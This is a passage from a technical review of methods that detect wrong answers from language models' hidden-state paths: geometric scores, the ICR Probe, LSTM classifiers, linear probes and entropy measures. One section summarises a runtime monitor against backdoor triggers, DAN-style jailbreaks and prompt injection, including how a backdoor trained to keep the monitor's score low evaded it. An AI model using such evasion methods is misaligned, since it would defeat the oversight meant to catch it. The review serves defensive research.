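Ang = (1/L) Σ A(l) / A(0, L),

where M(0, L) and A(0, L) are the distance and angle from the first state to the last. Mag is thus the arc length divided by the direct distance and by the number of steps. It is 0.33 for the straight path, the lowest possible value with three steps, and 1 for the reversing path. Ang is 0.33 and 1.28.

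In Qwen2 7B, correct answers tended to have a larger Mag and a smaller Ang than incorrect ones, so the path took a longer detour when the answer was right. The simpler of the two scores is therefore Mag − Ang, and a higher score means the answer is more likely to be correct. The straight path scores 0 and the reversing path −0.28. The other score treats each step as an arrow with length M(l) and direction A(l), averages the arrows and takes the length of the result. This is meant to limit the influence of a single extreme value.

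On average, the arrow score did better than measures of output confidence, though it was only moderately accurate outside mathematics. Across seven models with about 7 to 72 billion parameters, its mean AUROC was 0.75 on mathematics, against 0.66 for the entropy of the output. On reasoning, knowledge and reading comprehension it was between 0.64 and 0.65, while the best of ten other label-free methods reached 0.55 to 0.59. On mathematics with Qwen1.5 7B, the simpler score had an AUROC of 0.38, worse than chance, while the arrow score reached 0.77 on the same answers. Combining the features did not always help. For Llama 3 8B on mathematics, magnitude alone reached 0.745, against 0.731 for the arrow score.

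Wang and colleagues' method is "label-free" in the sense that they trained no classifier on right and wrong answers, but they did compare correct and incorrect answers to learn which sign to give each feature. The failure on Qwen1.5 shows that such a fixed rule may not carry over to another model. Setting an alarm threshold would also be hard without some labeled examples.

### The ICR Probe and the source of each update

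Two updates to the hidden state can be the same size even if one comes from attention and the other from the feed-forward network, which is thought to contribute knowledge stored in the model's weights. In *ICR Probe*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to measure the balance between the two sources at every layer, because they expect it to differ when a model hallucinates. Comparing the sizes of the two contributions would not be enough, because the feed-forward network works on the output of attention and may only reinforce it.

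Their score, called Information Contribution to Residual Stream (ICR), compares where attention was directed with where the hidden state moved. For one token at one layer, the computation has three steps:

1. Average the attention scores over all the layer's attention heads, which gives a weight for each token in the context.
2. Measure how far the update points in the direction of each context token's hidden state, and convert these lengths into a probability distribution with the softmax function.
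3. Compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, using only the tokens with the highest attention scores. This divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ.

Suppose attention gives three tokens the weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the update's distribution over the same tokens is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.01 bits, and Zhang and colleagues would attribute the update mainly to attention. If the distribution is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the divergence is 0.37 bits, and they would attribute the update mainly to the feed-forward network.

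The second attribution is less certain than the first. Attention transforms the hidden states of earlier tokens with learned matrices before adding the result to the residual stream, so an update that comes entirely from attention can still point away from those hidden states. A high score shows a mismatch between the update and the attention pattern, but not which component caused it.

Zhang and colleagues classify an answer by averaging the score over its tokens, which gives one number per layer, and feeding these numbers to a neural network with fewer than 16,000 parameters. These numbers show how the balance changes with depth, but not the direction in which the hidden state moved. In Qwen2.5 7B, the average score is low in the first four layers, peaks around layers 10 to 15 and falls again after layer 21. The profile is much the same on all four datasets they used.

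The main comparison is with SAPLMA, a 2023 probe that classifies the hidden state of a chosen layer. Across three models and four question-answering datasets, the ICR Probe had the higher AUROC in 10 of 12 combinations. Its largest advantage was on the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD with Gemma 2 9B (0.81 against 0.72). SAPLMA had the higher AUROC in the other two, on the trivia dataset TriviaQA with Qwen2.5 (0.82 against 0.77) and with Llama 3 8B (0.77 against 0.73). When the probes were trained on one dataset and tested on another, average AUROC fell by 8.6 percent for the ICR Probe and 10.2 percent for SAPLMA.

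Much of the signal does not depend on attention. When equal weights replace the attention scores, the score measures only how evenly the update points towards the context tokens. This version still reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80 on Gemma 2, compared with 0.80 to 0.84 for the full score. The probe is unreliable on single tokens. When a model wrongly answered "18.5 hectares", the probe assigned "hectares" a 4 percent chance of being correct, but assigned the digit 8 in the same answer a 99 percent chance.

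Later work casts doubt on how much the ICR Probe's added complexity contributes. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) compares detectors, including the ICR Probe, and concludes that a regularized linear probe on one layer matches or beats more complex designs. One of the four datasets, HaluEval, is also a doubtful test, because *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) reached an AUROC of 0.98 on a version of it by comparing only the texts of the answers.

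### Truth as a Trajectory

Damirchi and colleagues tested whether the simple measures work on ordinary multiple-choice questions. They ran the model on each question once per candidate answer, with that answer attached, and recorded the hidden states of every token at every layer. They then used the correct answers to search for rules, such as a difference in step size, that would pick out the correct candidate.

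Even with that advantage, no measure worked consistently. Step size did best. On Llama 3.1 8B it sometimes beat the model's own choice, the candidate with the highest length-adjusted probability, but it did not do so across datasets, and the results on Qwen2.5 14B were even less consistent. Restricting the path to the answer's tokens or to the last token, or averaging over tokens, made the results worse. Researchers also disagree about what a good path looks like. Wang and colleagues found longer detours in correct answers, whereas Damirchi and colleagues show an example plot in which correct answers follow smoother paths. That plot is weak evidence because it uses a projection chosen to separate correct from incorrect answers, but the disagreement is still a reason to doubt any general rule that smooth paths mean correct answers.

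The researchers therefore trained a classifier on the update vectors themselves, which keep the directions that the simple measures discard. The classifier is an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory of earlier items. It receives the updates from all layers for the first token, then those for the second token, and so on, so a text of 50 tokens in a 32-layer model becomes a sequence of 1,600 vectors. After the last vector, the network converts its memory into a probability that the candidate answer is correct.

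Using updates instead of hidden states is meant to remove information that stays constant from layer to layer, such as the identity of the word. If one layer's state is (5, 2) and the next is (5, 3), the update is (0, 1), which drops the constant 5. The removal is incomplete because layers also write information about words into the stream, and an LSTM that sums the updates could recover everything in the final hidden state except the embedding.

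The main test was transfer to new datasets. After training on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the LSTM averaged 79.3 percent accuracy on eight other datasets. A linear probe on the final token's hidden state at the middle layer averaged 70.5 percent. The LSTM also had the higher average with each of the other seven training sets, by 0.8 to 11.7 percentage points.

After training on ARC-Challenge, more than half of the LSTM's advantage over the probe comes from BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions about a passage. The LSTM scored 96.9 percent on BoolQ and the probe 55.5. Without BoolQ, their averages are 76.8 and 72.6 percent, a difference of about 4 points instead of 9. The LSTM's BoolQ score is also odd because an LSTM trained directly on BoolQ reached only 85.1 percent. Something about the format of the candidate answers might explain this better than a general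 sign of truth would.

Transfer in the other direction was weak. An LSTM trained on BoolQ averaged 53.0 percent on the other eight datasets, compared with 50.6 percent for the probe, and did worse than the probe on three of those datasets. Both classifiers seem to have learned something specific to yes-or-no questions.

As a baseline that requires no hidden states, Llama 3.1 8B was given a few solved examples in the prompt and chose among the candidates itself. It averaged 75.7 percent over all nine datasets. The LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge averaged 79.6 percent, about 4 points higher, and the linear probe averaged 71.0 percent, about 5 points lower.

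Damirchi and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, on the datasets not used for training. They did not run the two reduced versions of the path with OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions that come with a relevant fact.

| Classifier | Trained on ARC-Challenge | Trained on ARC-Easy | Trained on OpenBookQA |
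|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, middle layer, final token | 70.5 | 71.0 | 65.1 |
| LSTM, middle layer only, all tokens | 70.4 | 70.8 | not tested |
| LSTM, all layers, final token only | 73.7 | 76.1 | not tested |
| Order-free network on all updates | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 |
| LSTM on all updates | 79.3 | 76.3 | 76.8 |
| LSTM on all hidden states | 83.6 | 76.6 | 69.9 |

Reading several layers helped. An LSTM restricted to the middle layer did no better than the linear probe, even though it read every token. On ARC-Easy, the final token's path through the layers gave almost the full result by itself, while on ARC-Challenge the other tokens added more than 5 points.

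The order of the updates also seems to matter, but the evidence is less clear. The order-free network processes each update separately and averages the results, so their order doesn't affect its output. It transferred worse than the LSTM in all three cases. But after training on ARC-Challenge, it scored only 68.7 percent on new ARC-Challenge questions, below the linear probe's 75.3 percent. The network may therefore have been poorly fitted, in which case its worse transfer is only weak evidence that order matters.

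Updates transferred better than raw hidden states in some tests but not in others. The same LSTM did better on raw states after training on ARC-Challenge, by 4.3 points, and marginally better after training on ARC-Easy. It did better on updates only after training on OpenBookQA, by 7 points. Damirchi and colleagues suggest that raw states let the classifier rely on the factual passage in each OpenBookQA prompt. They found a similar pattern when they trained classifiers to detect toxic language: raw states always did better on the dataset used for training, but updates did better in three of four models on a separate dataset of subtler toxic statements. Subtracting neighboring layers may thus protect against some misleading cues but also remove useful information. In the preprint, Damirchi and colleagues wrote that "geometric invariants" distinguish valid reasoning. They changed the phrase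 to "structural patterns" in the version published at the ACL conference in July 2026, and this weaker wording fits the results better.

For monitoring, the method's main limitation is that it scores answers from the dataset. A model's own mistakes may produce different hidden-state paths from wrong answers that someone else wrote, and Damirchi and colleagues leave the model's own chains of reasoning to future work. Running the LSTM classifier after the model took 10.5 milliseconds per input, compared with 64 for the model, but they expect the added time to be negligible if the classifier runs alongside the model's layers.

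### Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints

A monitor can also learn what normal updates look like and raise an alarm when new ones differ, which requires no examples of failure. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) uses this approach against three kinds of attack. A backdoor is harmful behavior that someone has trained the model to show when it encounters a trigger, such as a particular word. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get around the model's safety training. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model has to process, such as an email.

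The method examines only the last token of the prompt, before the model writes anything. It first records the update d(l) at every layer for 200 normal prompts and computes the mean μ(l) and standard deviation σ(l) of each dimension. For a new prompt, the score of layer l is

s(l) = ‖(d(l) − μ(l)) / σ(l)‖,

where the division is separate for each dimension. This is a diagonal Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector is from the average in units of its usual variation. Suppose that one dimension normally varies by 10 and another by 0.1. A deviation of 5 in the first contributes only 0.5 to the distance, before squaring and adding, while a deviation of 0.5 in the second contributes 5. Small movements in dimensions that normally stay still therefore count for a lot.

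Scores from different layers have different scales and tend to rise and fall together. To combine them, the method subtracts each layer's usual score and divides by its usual spread, which gives a list z with one value per layer. It then computes a second Mahalanobis distance,

D = √((z − m)ᵀ P (z − m)),

where m is the average of z on the normal prompts and P is the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how the layers' scores vary together. With 28 to 48 layers and only 200 prompts, a direct estimate of this matrix would be unstable, so the researchers use Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, a standard technique that pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix.

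The alarm threshold also comes from the normal prompts. Min and colleagues leave out one prompt at a time, estimate the covariance matrix from the rest and score the omitted prompt. They set the threshold so that 10 percent of these scores exceed it. When a new prompt scores above the threshold, the system returns a fixed refusal instead of an answer. The method tests whether a path's updates are unusual, not whether the path settles, even though its name includes the word "convergence".

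The table shows the range of results across four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Input | Share flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor triggers (average per model) | 91–99% | 12–16% |
| Jailbreaks with the DAN role-play template | 92–100% | 13–22% |
| Jailbreaks with an automatically optimized suffix | 66–99% | 13–22% |
| Jailbreaks with milder role-play | 62–100% | 13–22% |
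| Harmful requests without a disguise | 27–92% | 13–22% |
| Injected text instructions | 100% | 13–19% |
| Injected code in emails | 100% | 13–19% |
| Injected code in programming questions | 43–100% | 13–19% |

The backdoor figures include two cases that Min and colleagues leave out of their headline averages because the altered models misbehaved even on normal prompts. The false positive rate exceeded the 10 percent target throughout. At 15 percent, a deployed system would refuse about one in seven ordinary requests. The normal prompts used for calibration must also match the kind of use being monitored, since calibrating on general instructions did not work for emails or programming questions.

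The high detection rates are partly due to how unusual the attacks look. In the smaller models, undisguised harmful requests were much harder to detect than the DAN template. The injected text in the printed examples also carries a bracketed label marking it as an instruction to the assistant, which a simple keyword search could find. Min and colleagues ruled out length as the explanation, because longer injections produced smaller increases in the score. They did not compare the injection results with those of a text-only detector, so the benefit of using hidden states to detect injections is unknown.

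The evidence for combining all the layers is stronger. Jailbreaks produced their largest deviations in early layers, most backdoors in middle or late layers, and injections usually in middle layers, although in programming questions the signal from injected text often came late. Min and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the method and trains a backdoor to keep D low. Under moderate pressure to keep D low, 97 percent of the triggers in one attack evaded a version that monitored a single layer, but only 15.5 percent evaded the full method. Under stronger pressure, 76.5 percent of the triggers in another attack evaded the full method.

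The method detects unusual prompts, but not wrong answers. On 817 TruthfulQA questions, with calibration on questions from the same dataset, its AUROC for predicting a wrong answer was between 0.48 and 0.58 in the three models tested. No single layer exceeded 0.62. Min and colleagues point out that a prompt that leads to a wrong answer need not be abnormal, since the error depends on the model's knowledge and may appear only during generation. They propose measuring how widely the scores vary across layers instead of how far they are from normal. That variation was clearly larger before wrong answers in Llama 3 8B, but the difference was of borderline significance in Qwen2.5 7B and absent in Gemma 2 9B.

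## Whether the path adds anything to a probe on one layer

A path through a 32-layer model contains 32 hidden states for each token, but one of them may be enough to detect a false answer. A probe on one layer is easier to train than a path classifier and needs less storage and computation. The path is therefore worth recording only if a path classifier outperforms such a probe.

### Logistic regression on one hidden state

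The plain alternative takes the hidden state h of one token at one layer, usually the last token of the answer. Logistic regression, the simplest kind of probe, computes

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b))),

where p is the estimated probability that the answer is false, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. For Llama 3.1 8B, training has to set 4,096 weights, often from only a few thousand answers, and so many weights can easily fit accidents of the sample. L2 regularization counters this by adding a penalty proportional to ‖w‖² to the training error. A weight then grows only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty.

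Probes of this kind go back to *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023), although its classifier, SAPLMA, was a small neural network. Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics. For five topics, they took facts from a table and made false statements by swapping in a value from another row, for example giving hydrogen the atomic number 34. They always tested the classifier on a topic excluded from its training data.

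Average accuracy was 71 percent with OPT-6.7B and 83 percent with Llama 2 7B. The same kind of classifier reached only 54 percent when it used sentence embeddings from BERT, an older text model, so the wording alone was of little use. OPT's 71 percent came from layer 20, compared with about 65 percent at the middle layer and 64 percent at the last. Accuracy at layer 20 also varied by topic, from 61 percent on animals to 81 percent on cities.

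*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) compares four kinds of probe on true and false statements. It reports the highest accuracy for logistic regression and another linear classifier, which both beat a neural network.

### A shift between two averages

Lee and colleagues investigated why such a simple probe works. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B with TruthfulQA, the dialogue part of HaluEval, and FaithDial, which tests whether conversational replies stay faithful to a source. The datasets supply both the true and the false answers, and the model only reads them. The probe uses the hidden state of the last token.

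The mean shift is the difference between the average hidden state of false answers and that of true answers:

δ = μ(false) − μ(true).

Projecting a hidden state onto δ gives a single number that can serve as a score. One can also remove δ from every hidden state and keep all the other directions. The table gives the AUROC for both methods, averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset.

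| What the classifier can use | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The mean-shift direction only | 0.834 |
| The mean shift and four other directions | 0.891 |
| All directions, without regularization | 0.928 |
| All directions, with regularization | 0.952 |
| All directions except the mean shift | 0.499 |

The other directions are worthless by themselves but still improve the probe by cancelling noise, as an example in two dimensions shows. Suppose that true answers have the hidden state (n, n) and false answers (n + 1, n), where n is noise that varies widely from answer to answer. The mean shift is (1, 0). The first number separates the classes poorly because the noise often exceeds the shift. The second number contains only noise, but subtracting it from the first gives 0 for every true answer and 1 for every false one.

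Something similar seems to happen in the real models. The mean shift alone scored 0.834 and the regularized probe scored 0.952, so the mean shift accounts for about three quarters of the probe's advantage over chance. A classifier that starts from the mean shift and corrects for noise shared between dimensions reached 0.920, which closes 73 percent of the gap between the two. The paper's title, *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, is therefore somewhat overstated.

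The fall to 0.499 is also weaker evidence than it looks. Removing δ gives the two classes the same average hidden state, and logistic regression fitted to such data gives every direction a weight of zero. Its score would drop to chance even if the classes still differed in another way, such as false answers being more widely scattered. Lee and colleagues provide better evidence that a linear probe is enough on these datasets. They trained a neural network, which could use that kind of difference, on the complete hidden states, and its AUROC stayed within 0.002 of the regularized probe's in all nine combinations.

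### Several layers without a path

The best layer was between 12 and 14 in Llama 3.1, between 14 and 16 in Mistral and 18 in Qwen2.5. To avoid choosing one, Lee and colleagues built LayerMix, which trains a regularized probe on every layer, ranks the probes by cross-validation within the training data, keeps the best five and averages their probabilities. LayerMix uses several layers but not the path, since the average would be the same if the layers came in a different order.

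They compared it with CLAP, which does use the order. CLAP, from *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (Suresh, Aljundi and colleagues, 2025), takes the last token's hidden state at every layer, compresses each to 128 numbers and feeds them as a sequence to a small transformer. The transformer's attention learns which layers to combine for each answer. The table shows results for both methods and several others on Lee and colleagues' data.

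| Method | What it reads | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LayerMix | five layers, averaged | 0.954 |
| Regularized probe | best layer, chosen in hindsight | 0.952 |
| Regularized probe | middle layer | 0.941 |
| CLAP | all layers, in order | 0.928 |
| Regularized probe | last layer | 0.918 |
| Joined states | three layers, end to end | 0.870 |
| Layer differences | updates between neighboring layers | 0.810 |
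| Simplified ICR Probe | length ratios and angles between neighboring layers | 0.798 |
| ICR Probe | match between attention and updates | 0.578 |

LayerMix beats the best single layer by only 0.002 and the middle layer by 0.013, so its main benefit is that nobody has to know the best layer in advance.

The low scores of the path methods should be interpreted with caution. Zhang and colleagues designed the ICR Probe for answers that the model is writing, but here the model reads finished answers. The simplified version also doesn't use attention, so it is a different method. The result for three joined layers is suspicious too. The middle layer alone reached 0.941, so a well-fitted classifier on three layers that include it should do at least about as well. The three-layer classifier reached 0.870, which suggests that classifiers with larger inputs were poorly fitted. The classifier on layer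 differences may have had the same problem.

Joined hidden states are an important comparison because a linear classifier can already extract the steps of the path from them. With three layers and weights a(1) and a(2) on the two steps,

a(1) · (h(2) − h(1)) + a(2) · (h(3) − h(2)) = −a(1) · h(1) + (a(1) − a(2)) · h(2) + a(2) · h(3).

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the three hidden states. A path can therefore add to a linear probe on several layers only through nonlinear features, such as step length, turning angle or an interaction between distant layers.

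The original results for CLAP are fairly consistent with this. Suresh and colleagues tested it on five models' own answers to trivia, search-engine and multi-step reasoning questions. On each model's most likely answers, CLAP's AUROC was 0.001 to 0.025 higher than that of a linear probe on the last layer. Lee and colleagues found a similar gain of 0.010, but in their data a probe on the middle layer outperformed CLAP. Much of CLAP's advantage may therefore come from comparing it with a poorly chosen layer. Attention between layers also made little difference on familiar data. For Llama 7B on TriviaQA, concatenating compressed states gave an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.82 for CLAP.

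### Transfer to new datasets

Most of these comparisons train and test on the same dataset. A classifier that uses whole paths might still be better at detecting errors in a dataset it was not trained on, and Damirchi and colleagues report this advantage for their LSTM.

Probes need to transfer better between datasets. Lee and colleagues found that the mean shift points in a different direction for each dataset. The average cosine between two datasets' directions is 0.12, which is low but above the 0.013 expected from random directions. When they used 500 labeled examples to adapt a Mistral probe from one dataset to another, its average AUROC was 0.70, compared with 0.93 for a probe trained on the target dataset.

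They attribute the difference in direction to different types of hallucination. As evidence, they split TruthfulQA into two halves with different question categories and found a cosine of 0.85 between the directions from the two halves. But both halves share a format and a source, so the cosine would also be high if the probe had learned quirks of TruthfulQA instead of a type of hallucination.

Reading many layers could help a probe transfer across tasks simply because the most informative layer depends on the task. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) shows that probes on early layers mostly detect whether a statement is affirmative or negated. At layer 7, the negation direction explained about 38 percent of the truth-related variance, and the general truth direction explained about 10 percent. Truth also became readable at different depths for simple facts and multi-step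 problems.

But the choice of layer explains only a small part of the LSTM's advantage. Damirchi and colleagues also trained linear probes on the 16 layers from the middle to the end of Llama 3.1 8B. The table compares average accuracy, in percent, over all nine datasets, including the one used for training.

| Training dataset | Probe, middle layer | Probe, best layer in hindsight | LSTM on all updates |
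|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 71.0 | 71.9 | 79.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 72.4 | 73.8 | 77.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 67.1 | 69.2 | 78.4 |

Even the probe on the best layer trails the LSTM by 4 to 9 points. But that probe uses the same layer for all nine datasets, and the researchers did not try averaging probes from several layers, as LayerMix does. On new questions from the training dataset, which is closer to Lee and colleagues' test, the LSTM's advantage was less consistent. It beat the middle-layer probe on five of eight datasets, by 1 to 8 points, and lost on the other three, by 1 to 4 points.

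Other studies also find that reading many layers does not make a probe transfer reliably. Suresh and colleagues compared CLAP on new datasets with a probe on the single layer that had done best in validation on the training dataset. CLAP's AUROC was 1.3 to 3.6 percent higher in four models and 1.6 percent lower in Llama 3.1 8B. But both methods can be close to chance on new data. With Llama 7B, CLAP's AUROC was only 0.57 when it was trained on trivia and tested on questions about cities. In *Hallucination Detection with the Internal Layers of LLMs*, Preiß (2025) tried 130 variants of a classifier that learns how much weight to give each layer. The method outperformed earlier probes on average but did not transfer reliably between benchmarks. A path classifier in *Representations in Motion* (2026) was above chance when trained on explicit lying and tested on implicit lying, but it was less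 accurate than when trained and tested in the same setting.

The findings of Lee and colleagues and Damirchi and colleagues are compatible because the two groups measured different things.

| | Lee and colleagues | Damirchi and colleagues | Suresh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to judge | supplied answers, mostly in dialogues | supplied answers to multiple-choice questions | the model's own answers |
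| Label | true or false version in the dataset | answer key | match with a reference answer |
| Main single-layer baseline | best layer, with strong regularization | middle layer | last layer |
| Main test | new examples from the same dataset | other datasets | same dataset, then other datasets |
| Measure | AUROC | accuracy | AUROC |

A path classifier may do slightly worse than a simple probe on a dataset where the probe is almost perfect, but beat it on another where the probe fails. Neither of these studies shows what happens when the model writes the answers. Lee and colleagues ran a small test of this with 817 answers to TruthfulQA by an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 7B. The mean shift they had learned from supplied answers gave an AUROC of 0.477 on the model's own answers, no better than guessing. The mean shift computed from the model's own answers was almost perpendicular to the one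 learned from supplied answers.

### Length and wording as shortcuts

A probe may also do well by detecting something that merely accompanies errors, such as answer length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines this with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three question-answering datasets, where another language model judged whether each answer was correct. The average AUROC of several detectors was as follows.

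| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
| Average length of several answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| Eigenscore, from the hidden states of several answers | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Semantic entropy, from the meanings of several answers | 0.773 | 0.732 |

In Mistral, average length did better than Eigenscore. Eigenscore also correlated with length at 0.83 in Llama and 0.89 in Mistral, so it may partly be a computationally heavy way to measure length. The comparison covers only detectors that need no labeled examples, so it doesn't show how much a trained probe relies on length.

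Lee and colleagues found almost no such effect. Length alone gave an AUROC of 0.546 on TruthfulQA, 0.610 on HaluEval and 0.511 on FaithDial, and correcting for length changed their probe's score by at most 0.003. The two results differ because Lee and colleagues used datasets that supply true and false answers of similar length. When models write the answers, the wrong ones tend to be longer, perhaps because the model elaborates on its first mistake. A length check on supplied answers therefore can't rule out that a probe relies on length when it monitors a model's own writing.

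The labels can make the problem worse. Many studies label an answer as false if its ROUGE score, which measures word overlap with a reference answer, is below 0.3. In *The Illusion of Progress*, answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below that limit, whether or not they were correct. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers raised the AUROC on one dataset from 0.852 to 0.935 without changing the facts. In a sample of 200 answers, human reviewers confirmed only 40 percent of the errors flagged by ROUGE. That sample deliberately included many disputed cases, so the share would probably be higher among ordinary answers. Suresh and colleagues also used a ROUGE limit of 0.3 for two of their three tasks. They cite earlier work in which such labels agreed with human ones 96 percent of the time, but some of CLAP's measured performance could still come from detecting length.

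Wording is another possible shortcut. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trains classifiers on the words alone, using sets of true and false statements that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023. In most of these sets, the words barely help predict whether a statement is true. In one test of transfer to negated translations, the word classifier had an accuracy of 0.50, while probes on two sizes of Llama 2 reached 0.96 and 0.99, so the probes must have used more than the wording. But when training used statements that one number is larger than another and testing used statements that it is smaller, the word classifier got every statement wrong, presumably because a pair of numbers that makes the first kind of statement true makes the second kind false. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model was right only 7 percent of the time, so it may have learned much the same cue.

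Lee and colleagues have no word-only baseline for their own datasets. HaluEval especially needs one because Hussain and Kantarcioglu did well on a version of it using only the text.

### Transfer between English and Arabic

A change of language is a harder test because it replaces all the words at once. *CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) tested six models that wrote their own answers to 772 TruthfulQA questions in English and in Arabic translation. GPT-4o labeled the answers. A small neural network then classified them using statistics of the output probabilities and measures of how hidden states and attention change between every second layer. The table gives the AUROC for each combination of training and test language.

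| Model | English to English | English to Arabic | Arabic to Arabic | Arabic to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allam 7B | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Silma 9B | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Aya 23 8B | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.57 |

The detector for Phi-4-mini performed almost as well when trained on Arabic and tested on English, or the reverse, while the detector for Silma did worse than guessing in both cases. Alansari and colleagues suggest that broadly multilingual models represent the two languages more similarly than Allam and Silma, which are optimized for Arabic. Aya fits this explanation only in part, since its detector dropped from 0.83 to 0.57 on English answers when trained on Arabic.

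To make the languages comparable, the researchers rescaled the features of the test answers using the distribution of those same answers. A deployed monitor would first have to collect a batch of answers in the new language, though it would not need labels for them.

They also trained detectors on either the Arabic TruthfulQA or HalluScore, a separate set of Arabic questions, and tested them on the other. In four of the six models, a detector trained on TruthfulQA did better on HalluScore than one trained on HalluScore itself, with an AUROC as high as 0.86 for Aya. These figures are very uncertain. The reported scores imply that Aya answered only about 12 of the 206 test questions correctly and Phi-4-mini about 9, so a few more or fewer correct answers could change the AUROC considerably. The results show that features of the path can fail to transfer, but not whether a simpler probe would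 do better, because Alansari and colleagues did not test a probe on one layer.

### A comparison that would decide

A decisive experiment would use answers that the models write themselves, on eight or more datasets and in at least two languages. Labels would depend on the meaning of the answer instead of its overlap with a reference. Each detector would train on all datasets but one and then face the remaining one, until every dataset had served as the test. Five detectors would be enough:

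- a classifier that sees only the words and length of the answer
- a score based on the model's output confidence
- a regularized probe on the layer that works best across the training datasets
- an average of regularized probes on many layers
- a path classifier that reads the same layers in order

The last three would have to read the same tokens, train on the same examples and be tuned equally carefully. Otherwise, a path classifier that reads the whole answer could beat a probe on the final token just because it processes more text. The test sets should also include pairs of right and wrong answers of equal length.

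The comparison between the averaged probes and the path classifier matters most. Both use the same hidden states, but only the path classifier can respond to how one state relates to another. If it does better on most of the unseen datasets, the path adds something. If the averaged probes do just as well and both beat the single layer, the benefit comes from reading more layers, and a method like LayerMix achieves it with less computation. Results should be reported per dataset, because one unusual dataset can dominate the average, as BoolQ did for the LSTM trained on ARC-Challenge.

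## Entropy over the course of an answer

A path classifier is worth using only if it beats output confidence, which also has a trajectory. Researchers usually measure confidence by computing entropy at each token or step, then examine how it changes over the answer, mostly without recording hidden states.

For outcomes with probabilities p(i), the entropy is

H = −Σ p(i) log p(i).

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If a model gives three possible next tokens the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats. It would be 0 if one token had all the probability, and 1.10 if the three were equally likely.

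### Tokens, answers and meanings

The formula gives different quantities depending on which outcomes it covers.

| Quantity | Outcomes | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token entropy | tokens that could come next | almost none |
| Answer entropy | final answers reached by continuing a partial solution several times | several short continuations per step |
| Semantic entropy | meanings of several complete answers to one question | typically 5 to 10 answers, plus comparing them |

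Next-token entropy reflects uncertainty about both content and wording. If a model splits its probability between "so" and "therefore" but every continuation ends in 12, its next-token entropy is high and its answer entropy is 0. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) reports that in solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy was often high at connecting words and at points where the reasoning could branch, and low on routine steps, whether or not the solution was correct. Some low-entropy tokens were mistakes.

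### Semantic entropy and its probes

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues published a journal version in *Nature* in 2024. The method has three steps:

1. Sample about ten answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a language model.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups' shares.

Suppose four of ten answers are "Paris", three are "It's Paris" and three are "The capital of France is Paris". The entropy over exact wordings is 1.09 nats, but the semantic entropy is 0. If the answers were Naples, Rome and Berlin in the same proportions, the semantic entropy would be 1.09 nats.

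Computing semantic entropy requires sampling several answers, which takes 5 to 10 times as much computation as generating one. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tried to avoid this by predicting semantic entropy from one hidden state. For each training question, they recorded a hidden state from a single answer, then sampled ten more answers to compute the semantic entropy. They split the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups and trained a logistic regression probe to predict the group from the hidden state. Training doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and a probe on the last token of the prompt can estimate uncertainty before the model writes anything. The probes transferred to new tasks better than probes trained on correctness, but they did not perform as well as the full sampling method.

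Both methods remain in use. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, includes semantic entropy, and *SEReDeEP* (2025) builds the probes into a detector for models that answer from retrieved documents. The Bayesian estimate in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) needs 41 percent fewer sampled answers on average for the same performance.

Some weaknesses come from the estimate itself. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) notes that a small sample can miss plausible meanings and that sorting answers into strict groups ignores degrees of similarity. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that a slight change to the model can considerably change the probabilities of its answers.

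A more basic weakness is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues in which semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88 for errors that varied between samples, but only 0.46 for errors that appeared in every sample.

### EDIS and spikes in next-token entropy

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EDIS*, propose that wrong solutions show unstable entropy, and they count two kinds of spike. A burst spike is a rise of more than a threshold τ(b) over a window of w tokens:

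H(t+w) − H(t) > τ(b).

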